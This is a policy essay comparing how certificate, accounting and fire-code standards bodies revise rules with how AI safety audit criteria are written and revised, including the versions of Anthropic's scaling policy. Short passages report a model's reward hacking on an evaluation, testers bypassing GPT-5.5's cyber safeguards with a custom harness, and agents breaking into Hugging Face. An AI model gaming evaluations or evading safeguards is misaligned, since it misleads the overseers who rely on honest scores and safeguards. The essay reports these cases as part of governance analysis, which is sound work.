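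Any voting member can propose a change, and two other members must endorse it. At least seven days of public discussion follow, then exactly seven days of voting by email on a public list. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate companies and, counted separately, half plus one of the votes cast by browser makers. Abstentions do not count. More than half of the currently active members must take part. Members then have 30 or 60 days to declare any patents that the new rule would require others to use, and a declaration cancels the vote until a special group has looked into it. If nobody declares a patent, the change can be final 44 days after the proposal is published, plus a few days for administration.

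The Forum's longest dispute has been over how long a certificate should last. Like an AI audit's conclusion, a certificate is accurate on the day of issue but may not stay so. The domain may change owners, or a criminal may steal the site's secret key. The authority can revoke the certificate, but browsers do not reliably detect this. A short lifetime limits the damage even when a browser misses the revocation.

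In February 2017 the Forum voted on cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from about three years to about one. Certificate companies rejected the proposal by 24 votes to 1, as Helme recounts in *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*. Only Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, voted for it. The Forum then settled on 825 days, a little over two years.

A second attempt in September 2019 would have cut the limit to about one year. Its sponsors, led by Google, pointed out in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) that a certificate company could reuse an old identity check for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a mistake could last four and a half years. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour. The certificate companies voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstentions. The proposal failed because it needed two-thirds of the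 certificate companies' votes and got 35%.

Writing for the certificate company Entrust on the Forum's mailing list, Bailey (2019) complained in *Ballot SC22* that the proposal addressed hypothetical problems and that its sponsors had provided no comprehensive security analysis. Bailey also cited surveys of website owners, who would have to do the extra work and have no vote in the Forum. Of the DigiCert customers who responded, 81% opposed the change and 70% had no automatic way of replacing certificates. The surveys came from companies with a commercial interest in the result, and only some customers answered, but they were the only measure of owners' views in Bailey's message.

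In February 2020, about five months after the vote, Apple announced that its products would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that lasted more than 398 days, according to Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020). Few websites can do without visitors who use iPhones, so the limit the Forum had voted down now applied in practice to nearly everyone. Apple exempted existing certificates. Sectigo told customers in *Apple to Limit Accepted TLS Certificate Duration to One Year* that two-year certificates issued before the deadline would work for their full term, which for the last of them meant until early December 2022.

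In 2025, Apple proposed a much larger cut to the maximum lifetime of certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set out a schedule for reducing the limit from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Discussion opened on 28 January, and voting ran from 4 to 11 April. Twenty-five certificate companies voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. All four browser makers that took part voted in favour. The patent review ended on 13 May. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* (2026) reports that the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027.

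At least six of the companies that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes in 2025. Three others, including Entrust, moved from no to abstention. Why they changed is unclear from the results. One likely reason is that Apple had shown that voting no could not preserve the old limit, so the companies had more to gain from negotiating the timetable. But the 2025 proposal also gave everyone almost four years to adapt, while the 2019 version would have taken effect after about seven months. Automatic renewal had also become easier. The sponsors wrote that nobody could predict all the effects of such a change. They wanted to give early warning and make the change in several steps, so that the Forum could alter course if something went wrong.

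Website owners are still adapting to shorter certificate lifetimes. In a 2025 survey by the security company CyberArk, cited by TechTarget, 72% of organisations had suffered at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year, before any of the new limits applied. The certificate issuer Let's Encrypt is ahead of the schedule and will cut its standard lifetime from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026). It will not revoke any valid certificate, and expects the last 90-day one to expire on 11 May.

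Certificate companies and browser makers vote separately, so neither group can write the rules alone, at least inside the Forum. Certificate companies outnumbered browser makers by about seven to one in the 2025 vote and could have passed any rule on their own if all the votes had been counted together. However, the browser makers' group has become very small. Apple and Mozilla were the only browser makers that voted on a routine clean-up of the rules, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC095v3* (2026). Passing it required half plus one of the group's votes, which meant both, so either company could have blocked the change.

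The Forum also has no voting category for auditors, although they check certificate companies against its rules. Bodies that represent auditors or write their audit schemes have taken part as associate members, who may attend meetings but cannot propose rule changes or vote. This keeps auditors from judging companies against rules they voted for, but it also means that auditors, who see how the rules work in practice, have to persuade others to change them.

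### Interim standards that lasted 23 years

The PCAOB needed standards as soon as it began work, so in April 2003 it adopted existing ones "on an interim basis" from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own body. It has since updated or replaced a number of them, according to its agenda as of November 2026, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The rest, including those on ethics and auditor independence, are still in force substantially as adopted. PCAOB staff plan to have a proposal on independence ready in the first quarter of 2027.

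Adopting the profession's standards was a reasonable way to start, but it was a mistake to give them no expiry date. Each one stays in force until it is replaced, which takes staff time, public consultation, a board vote and SEC approval. An NFPA interim amendment, by contrast, lapses with the next edition unless someone makes the case for it again.

The PCAOB can revise its rules quickly when its leaders want to. In 2024 it adopted QC 1000, a standard for the systems audit firms use to check the quality of their own work. It delayed the start date, and on 9 June 2026 a new board proposed withdrawing parts of the standard. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that these included a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate those systems. The board adopted its amendments on 9 September, the SEC approved them on 2 November,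 and they take effect on 15 December, just over six months after the proposal. Firms have 43 days to prepare after the SEC's approval.

The reversal followed a change of leadership. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members and must approve its budget and standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back* (2026). The SEC replaced four of the five in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported that in May the new board dropped nearly all the projects it had inherited and kept only one, on technology in auditing. The board had already set aside work on how auditors should respond when a client breaks the law, and on performance measures for audit firms. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026) describes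 these projects as far advanced or recently complete. Some investor advocates had supported them, and audit firms had criticised them.

In June 2026 the new board asked for public comments on its agenda and how it sets standards, which the PCAOB (2026) describes as the first request of its kind. The project on clients' illegal acts has since returned to the agenda, though the staff are still working out a plan. As of November the PCAOB was also preparing guidance for auditors on how companies and auditors use what it calls "super intelligence". The board can issue such guidance much faster than a standard, but can't use it to impose new duties.

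### What fast revision costs

Part of the Forum's speed comes from voting on small changes. A proposal can contain only the lines that would change, and every stage has a deadline. The Forum revised its rules for email certificates three more times between May and November 2026, but it has not changed its rules for signing software, which follow the same procedure, since August 2024. A quick procedure is therefore not enough by itself to cause revision. The speed also leaves less time for consultation. Seven days is enough for a specialist who follows the mailing list, but a hospital that runs its own website would probably not hear of the proposal in time. The sponsors of the larger change in 2025 allowed more than two months.

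An emergency route saves time in much the same way, by consulting fewer people. NFPA limits the harm this can do by holding a separate vote on urgency and making emergency rules expire automatically. But the vote lets a quarter of the committee delay a correction that most members consider urgent, and the expiry means that the committee has to debate even a successful rule in full again for the next edition.

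Future-dated requirements let a standards body settle its text before everyone is ready to comply. This helps when compliance means buying equipment or rebuilding software, as it did for many merchants. But the delay also leaves a known weakness unchecked and gives those affected more time to lobby against the rule. In AI, a rule could easily become obsolete before it takes effect. Models became too capable for the FrontierMath test, for example, in a fraction of the three years that merchants had to meet most of their new requirements.

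A fixed date in a proposal can also delay the vote itself. If the discussion runs long, the date comes too close and the sponsor has to start again. In May 2025 an engineer at Let's Encrypt suggested in the CA/Browser Forum's *Discussion Period* (2025) that a proposal could state only the length of the transition, and the Forum would work out the date once the rule had passed. Members could then debate how long the work would take without worrying about the date.

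Shorter certificate lifetimes let later rule changes take full effect sooner. When certificates lasted 825 days, a new rule took more than two years to reach all of them, unless someone revoked valid ones. Under a 47-day limit, it will take less than seven weeks. An audit body could speed up its own revisions by issuing conclusions that expire after a few months. But each renewal is another chance for something to go wrong, and an AI audit is much harder to automate than a certificate renewal.

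The quickest changes came where power was concentrated. Apple needed no vote to impose its limit, and the PCAOB's new board could undo part of a 2024 standard within a year of taking office. Whether this is legitimate depends on whom the decision-maker answers to. Apple could say it was protecting its users, and every browser maker in the 2019 vote had agreed with it, but the website owners who had to do the work had no way to remove Apple as a decision-maker. The PCAOB's members answer to the SEC, and through it to an elected government. That gives their decisions a better claim to legitimacy, but it also means an election can change the standards before firms have finished preparing for them.

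## How are AI safety audit criteria written and revised today?

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB or the CA/Browser Forum, so auditors piece their criteria together from company frameworks, guidance and a small body of law. Evaluators have also started to write conduct standards for themselves. Most of these texts date from 2025 or 2026, and few are binding.

### Company frameworks as criteria

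In November 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic was handling the danger that AI systems would take over much of the work of developing AI. METR used Anthropic's own early warning threshold for this danger as a criterion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

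An auditor can use a criterion that the company wrote and still reach a conclusion that is awkward for the company. But the company also writes the next version, and no outsider votes on it. Frequent revision can weaken a framework as easily as strengthen it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and three more versions by May 2025, the last six weeks after the one before. OpenAI published a trial version in December 2023 and replaced it 16 months later. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

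Companies also borrow from one another's frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in 2024 and updated in March and December 2025, tracks the overlap. The 2025 editions compare the policies of twelve companies. Common features include protection against model theft, conditions for halting deployment or development, a commitment to update the policy, and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. For the chemical weapon claim, the threshold might be the point at which a model gives an unskilled person meaningful help.

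Capability thresholds show how one company's practice can become a general expectation. Anthropic built its 2023 framework around these thresholds, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own versions. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to explain how they define and assess such thresholds.

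A list like METR's makes it easy to see what a company has left out, but it only describes what companies have written, and twelve companies could agree on a threshold that is too high. SB 53 has made the difference between description and requirement less clear, because it requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If enough companies adopt a weak practice, it may start to look like the consensus. METR is also not a detached observer, because it helped develop the type of policy it now reviews companies against. It argued for such policies in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

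### A conduct standard from the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, an evaluator completes a checklist about the evaluation and can publish the answers with the report.

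AEF-1 requires that the AI company had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the audited company holds in the evaluator. One checklist item covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

The checklist question on employment covers only simultaneous employment, so someone who leaves an AI company's safety team in March and starts auditing its weapon claim in April can truthfully answer "No". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the question also misses past consulting and pending job offers. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so readers could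 learn of the talks, but not from the checklist.

Other fields have rules for competing interests. The scientific journal PNAS treats them as relevant if they fall within the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bans only the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, so an AI company could control its rival's evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

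The criticism of the employment question seems right, and the question could easily be extended to cover the previous four years and any discussions about a job. This would not shut former employees out of a small profession, because the PNAS rule requires only disclosure. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers job offers already, but the checklist encourages the same "checklist compliance" that Munter complained about among financial auditors.

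AEF-1 binds only evaluators who choose to follow it. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This open letter of 18 September added demands for evaluators who work inside AI companies, including access equal to that of highly privileged employees and protection from retaliation. It cites AEF-1 as one example of conditions that should be standardised and enforced, and says far more work is needed. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not bind any organisation.

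### What the companies recommend

Industry guidance on outside testing is also voluntary, but it comes from the companies that auditors would examine. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes practices among its member firms. Internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can contribute at both stages.

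The report gives outsiders three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In the weapon case, an outsider might confirm the company's result by checking its volunteer trial. A second team could make the result more robust by testing the claim with a different method. Chemists could supplement the company's staff if nobody there knew where beginners usually fail.

Nine months later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), dated 29 May, went into much more technical detail. It starts from the fact that evaluators used to treat models like chatbots, asking a question and grading the answer. Current models work through long tasks with tools, and their performance depends heavily on the "harness", the software that gives them tools, tracks their progress and lets them retry after a mistake. A model may finish a task in one harness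 but not in another.

The right test depends on the claim being tested. To find out the most a model can do, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness and a budget that a capable user might spend. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, the evaluator should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question.

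When AISI raised the budget for a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such a score as performance at that budget, not as the most the model can do. If a criterion required only that the model fail this cyber test, the auditor could decide the result by choosing the budget.

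Evaluators also have to check whether the model got its score legitimately. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, meaning it had exploited a shortcut to get credit without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

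OpenAI wants future standards to require evaluators to report the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks for distortions in the results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents these practices as a foundation for standards that would make results comparable.

Some of the rules OpenAI proposes for auditors go against its own interests, which eases the natural suspicion of a company under audit proposing them. Stronger harnesses and larger budgets make its models look more dangerous, and OpenAI describes how AISI's testers used a custom harness to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Other recommendations are more debatable. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, because customers are likely to use it. It also warns that too large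 a budget can overstate a danger but doesn't say how much is too much, so an auditor and a company could easily disagree about what a credible attacker would spend.

The playbook gives a good example of how to revise a test. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models with the new setup. Readers could then tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a different test. Retesting costs money and works only while the older models are still available, but it addresses the common complaint that results can't be compared after a test is revised.

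OpenAI's playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. If so, a standards body could reasonably require companies to disclose their evidence on this risk now, but setting a pass mark would be premature.

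### From agreed principles to government guidance

Governments have tried to reach agreement before writing detailed instructions. The international network of AI measurement institutes, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, met with industry and researchers in San Diego in late 2025. In February 2026 it published eight areas of consensus and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The agreed points were very general: evaluators should know what they are testing for, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, report uncertainty, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

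Individual members had written papers on three of the five questions by July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. France's suggested that evaluators with little money start from the decision their work will inform, then use light tests to see where deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and the kind of use it represents, such as a typical user or a malicious one. It favours openness, except for details that could help someone cause harm. UK AISI's post lists no paper on the other two questions, which are whether evaluations should rest on a theory of how harm would occur and how flexible report templates should be.

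The same month, NAAIMES published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which turns some of the February principles into steps. To "have a clear objective", for instance, evaluators first decide why the test is needed, then define exactly what it should measure, and then justify their choice of tasks. Evaluators who use software to grade answers should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements. If they adjust the prompts between runs, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

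The guidance is much narrower than the principles and covers only existing automated tests of models. An auditor of the weapon claim could use it to choose and run a set of chemistry questions. It wouldn't help the auditor attack the safeguards or organise the volunteer trial, because it excludes red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. It also excludes tests of how a model is inclined to behave, which are missing from OpenAI's playbook too. It doesn't cover interpreting results either, so the auditor would have no help in deciding what score should count as a pass.

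The NAAIMES document builds heavily on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and links to an initial public draft of it. This meant the network didn't have to start from scratch, but the two documents could become inconsistent if NIST changes its draft. Both documents are voluntary. The network plans to write about agents next.

A second NIST project could lead to a formal international standard on testing and evaluating AI. Because methods are changing quickly, NIST proposed a high-level draft that doesn't prescribe particular tests. NIST does not expect to maintain the text after handing it over, and will have no more influence on the result than a typical contributor to a national standards body. The draft would then go through ISO's slow process.

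The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, has offered to supply the missing detail. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and pointed NIST to practices documented in the Forum's own reports, including the one on third-party assessments. If NIST and then ISO accepted this, a description of member companies' practices could become part of an international standard. In August 2026, NIST also asked for comments on an evaluation framework that users could adapt to anything from statistical models to agents (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2026). It particularly wanted to hear from organisations that carry out evaluations and people who use the reports.

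### The European code

The European Union has gone furthest towards routinely requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2026.

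Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, with two main exceptions. A company may go without independent evaluators if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. It may also go without them if it searches early and openly but finds no one qualified, though it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. The second exception is practical while there are few evaluators, but it also lets companies skip independent evaluation when evaluators are scarce.

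The Code mostly sets out principles. NAAIMES notes that the Code's third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects what the test was supposed to measure), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). The EU's AI Office has begun to fill in some of the detail. It held a workshop on what should make an evaluator qualified and independent, and published a report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

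Companies must assess their own frameworks at least once a year and update them where necessary. A company can therefore change its thresholds under the Code while the Code stays the same, and the AI Office has to judge whether the new thresholds are still acceptable. The AI Act also requires the AI Office to encourage and assist reviews of the Code itself, especially as formal standards emerge. Once European standards cover the same duties, companies will be able to use those standards to show that they comply.

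### California and Washington

California's SB 53 lets each large AI developer set its own safety criteria, but the developer must publish them in a safety framework and follow it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an independent audit, but the framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

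Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, and whether it should require evaluators inside companies that develop the most powerful systems. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the verification law, has called on countries and AI companies to create standards committees.

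The federal government has its own criteria but is keeping them secret. A June 2026 executive order required a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a process for examining models up to 30 days before release. By August the White House was saying it would not publish the resulting framework, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Private auditors cannot apply secret criteria, and outsiders cannot tell when the criteria change or whether officials apply them equally to every company.

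De Mooy accepts that some secrecy is reasonable and suggests following the approach used in export controls. For decades the US government published the technical limits above which encryption or computer hardware needed review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the capability level that triggers a review and keep the test questions private, which would also reduce the risk of the questions leaking.

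Congress has not decided who should write audit criteria. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce independent audits and security testing. Anthropic has been circulating a different bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reports that under this draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, the government would have one less way to control the quality of auditors. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic has said that this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. AI companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House in September to work with outside auditors, but NPR found that evaluators still lack a uniform set of rules.

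### How quickly each source has changed

| Source | Who can change it | Whom it binds | Dates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | The company, by its own promise; large developers also by law in California | Anthropic: September 2023, October 2024, March and May 2025; OpenAI: December 2023, April 2025 |
| METR's *Common Elements* | METR | Nobody | First edition in 2024; updates in March and December 2025 |
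| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators who adopt it | December 2025; open letter with further conditions in September 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Its member companies | Nobody | August 2025 |
| OpenAI's playbook | OpenAI | Nobody | May 2026 |
| International network's guidance | Ten members, by agreement | Nobody | Principles in February 2026; guidance in July 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with experts and participants | Companies that sign | Three drafts from November 2024 to March 2025; final text in July 2025 |
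| California's laws | State legislature and governor | Large developers; the 2026 laws also cover evaluators | September 2025 and September 2026 |

Many of these texts are still first editions, so their dates are better evidence of how quickly people can write criteria than of how quickly they revise them. Company frameworks have the longest record of revision, with six weeks to 16 months between revisions. A company can move that fast because it doesn't need anyone else's consent. The EU process involved many more people and took about eight months from first draft to final code. California passed its laws on evaluators a year after SB 53.

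The network went from principles to guidance in five months, which is quick for ten governments and institutions. It was this fast partly because it started with the most familiar kind of test and left agents for later. The guidance came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

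## Who should decide on changes, and how can revision avoid weakening the criteria?

Whoever wrote a set of AI audit criteria can usually change it without anyone else's approval. Anthropic has this power over its own safety framework, but it writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, that the best system would probably have third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. People who support this idea still disagree about who the third parties should be.

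### Five possible authorities

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, made up of people who build audit methods and carry out audits, with help from regulators and industry. It would issue guidance and leave regulation to governments. They point to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which gives guidance in the United States whenever a new accounting problem comes up. A similar board for AI audits could respond soon after a problem appeared. If an auditor didn't know whether a criterion written for chatbots covered an agent, the board could answer, and other auditors could follow its guidance.

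The main worry is industry capture, in which the companies under supervision come to control the supervisors. Manheim and colleagues consider some capture the default in modern industries and concede that a board would not solve it by itself. They hope that if the board worked in the open, everyone could at least see what progress it was making. But judging that progress takes expertise, and experts without a stake in the outcome are scarce. Many evaluators have commercial relationships with the companies they might evaluate, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

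Brundage and colleagues propose a private non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards, so even if the industry captured the body, officials who don't depend on the industry would still have to approve them. This step would slow revision. In 2026 the SEC took 54 days to approve the PCAOB's changes to its quality-control standard. In a 54-day period that spring, Anthropic went from version 3.1 of its policy to version 3.3. Elections can also change what a government will approve.

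BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, thinks the field is wasting effort rebuilding a profession that already exists. ISAE 3000, the assurance standard it favours, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The criterion "the model is safe" would fail these requirements because nobody could say what evidence would settle it. BABL AI's best evidence comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled its audit method on ISAE 3000, and BABL AI, which had lobbied for this, reports that the framework worked in practice.

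The same audits also showed the limits of BABL AI's proposal. Criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved were largely missing, so each audit firm had to develop its own. Assurance professionals can assess whether a criterion is suitable, but someone still has to write it. BABL AI also admits that people with the technical skills often lack assurance training, and vice versa.

Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted licensed independent verification organisations. Under this model, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to verify them, and each body develops its own tests. Several bodies can then try different methods at once, and one body's mistake doesn't bind the others. But companies could choose the most lenient verifier. Buyers would also struggle to compare the results. For example, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane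 Intelligence, told Fathom in an interview that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what counts as good. Fathom wants baseline criteria that every evaluator must address, but someone would still have to write and revise them. In April 2026 Virginia's legislature ordered a study of whether such organisations are feasible, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist. The report was due on 1 November.

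Industry could revise the criteria most quickly, because companies often learn of a new failure first and can publish guidance without waiting for a vote. Manheim and colleagues object that nobody would accept a business setting the standards for its own financial audit. They regard some voluntary industry schemes as nearly explicit attempts to pre-empt regulation.

This disagreement comes partly from confusing different powers. ISAE 3000 covers how an auditor reaches a conclusion, and a licence covers who may audit. Neither settles who may change the criteria, so both need something like a board to decide that. A sensible design would combine the working method of Manheim's board with the accountability of Brundage's. Company experts would give evidence but not vote, as on some medical panels where members with competing interests may speak. Government approval matters most for changes that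 weaken a criterion, since a board captured by companies would want those most.

### Authors who also judge

METR reviews Anthropic against a type of policy that METR helped invent. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and is now at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he hoped such policies would make companies work urgently on safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR's November review was also critical. Two reviews by one evaluator are weak evidence, though, and they test only whether METR applies the criterion strictly. Someone who wrote a criterion is more likely to show bias by being reluctant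 to admit that the criterion itself is bad. METR can find a company on the wrong side of a threshold without asking whether thresholds are a good way to control companies, so someone else should examine that question.

Writing a criterion with a single client is riskier, because the evaluator may fit it to what that client can manage. In a larger profession, whoever drafted a criterion could stay out of the first audits under it. With so few evaluators, a more realistic rule would require anyone who drafted a criterion to disclose this in every report and have a second organisation check the result.

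Companies also propose their own practices as criteria. Anthropic hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Such a proposal at least shows that one company can meet the criterion.

A criterion proposed by a company may fit that company's own methods too closely. Suppose a company screens every chemistry question with a separate filter and proposes that all developers must do the same. It would pass, while a rival that kept weapons knowledge out of its model's training data would fail, though the rival's model may be safer. The first company would still pass even if attackers later learned to defeat filters. A board reviewing the proposal could avoid this by rewriting the criterion to measure an outcome, such as the share of expert attacks that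 succeed, and testing it first on a company that uses a different method.

### The case for revising early and often

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends unfinished criteria. Regulators of drugs and nuclear power can rely on established tests or calculations, but nobody has case studies or accident statistics for AI weapons risk, and good evidence may not exist until the dangerous systems do. Research alone could take decades to produce mature risk management. He therefore wants companies to treat safety commitments like software, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and improving it.

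He accepts that the early versions will be vague and poorly justified. He thinks critics would do more good by asking how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. He also thinks policymakers should encourage continuous revision rather than choose between detailed rules now and no rules until the science matures.

Karnofsky is right that waiting for mature criteria would leave auditors with nothing to apply. But the comparison with software is imperfect, because users complain when software fails, whereas feedback on safety criteria is lopsided. A requirement that is too strict costs the company money from the first day, and its staff will notice. One that is too weak may cause no problems until there is an accident, which could happen years later and to somebody else. A company that learns from experience will therefore hear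 more reasons to loosen its criteria than to tighten them, even if everyone involved is honest. Critics need to check whether changes loosen or tighten the criteria, as well as how many there are.

A revision can remove a requirement because it has become inconvenient, even though the danger it addresses remains. It can also change the scoring so much that nobody can tell whether a company has improved. If the old and new versions both stay available permanently, companies can choose whichever suits them, and the weaker version becomes the standard in practice. Payment card businesses could choose between versions for two years, but that choice ended on a fixed date.

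### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy is a good test case because the company has published nine versions and given reasons for most of the changes between them. Five of the nine appeared between February and July 2026.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed | Anthropic's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; outside expert input | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin; the ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Frequent tests left less time for better ones; the science could not support a precise margin; the original trigger was set too low |
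| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | A promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Protection of models against sophisticated insiders, under the standard then called ASL-3 | Theft by insiders added little to the risks in question |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A public safety roadmap; risk reports every three to six months; outside review in some cases | The unconditional promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | If one company paused alone, less careful rivals could set the pace |
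| 3.1–3.3, April–May 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing clearly; two thresholds reworded | Clearer wording and a closer match to the intended threats |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose each redaction | A narrower reading of the AI research threshold; fully unredacted reports for at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance | The threshold was hard to define; some information had become too sensitive |

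The change to the testing interval is a small example of a rule being relaxed for convenience. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy's web page that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then doubled the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The reason is plausible, but a two-week grace period would also have covered a three-day delay.

Version 2.2 raises more doubt because of its timing. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. Anthropic may be right, but it was badly placed to decide which parts of the standard were unnecessary when it was about to have to meet them.

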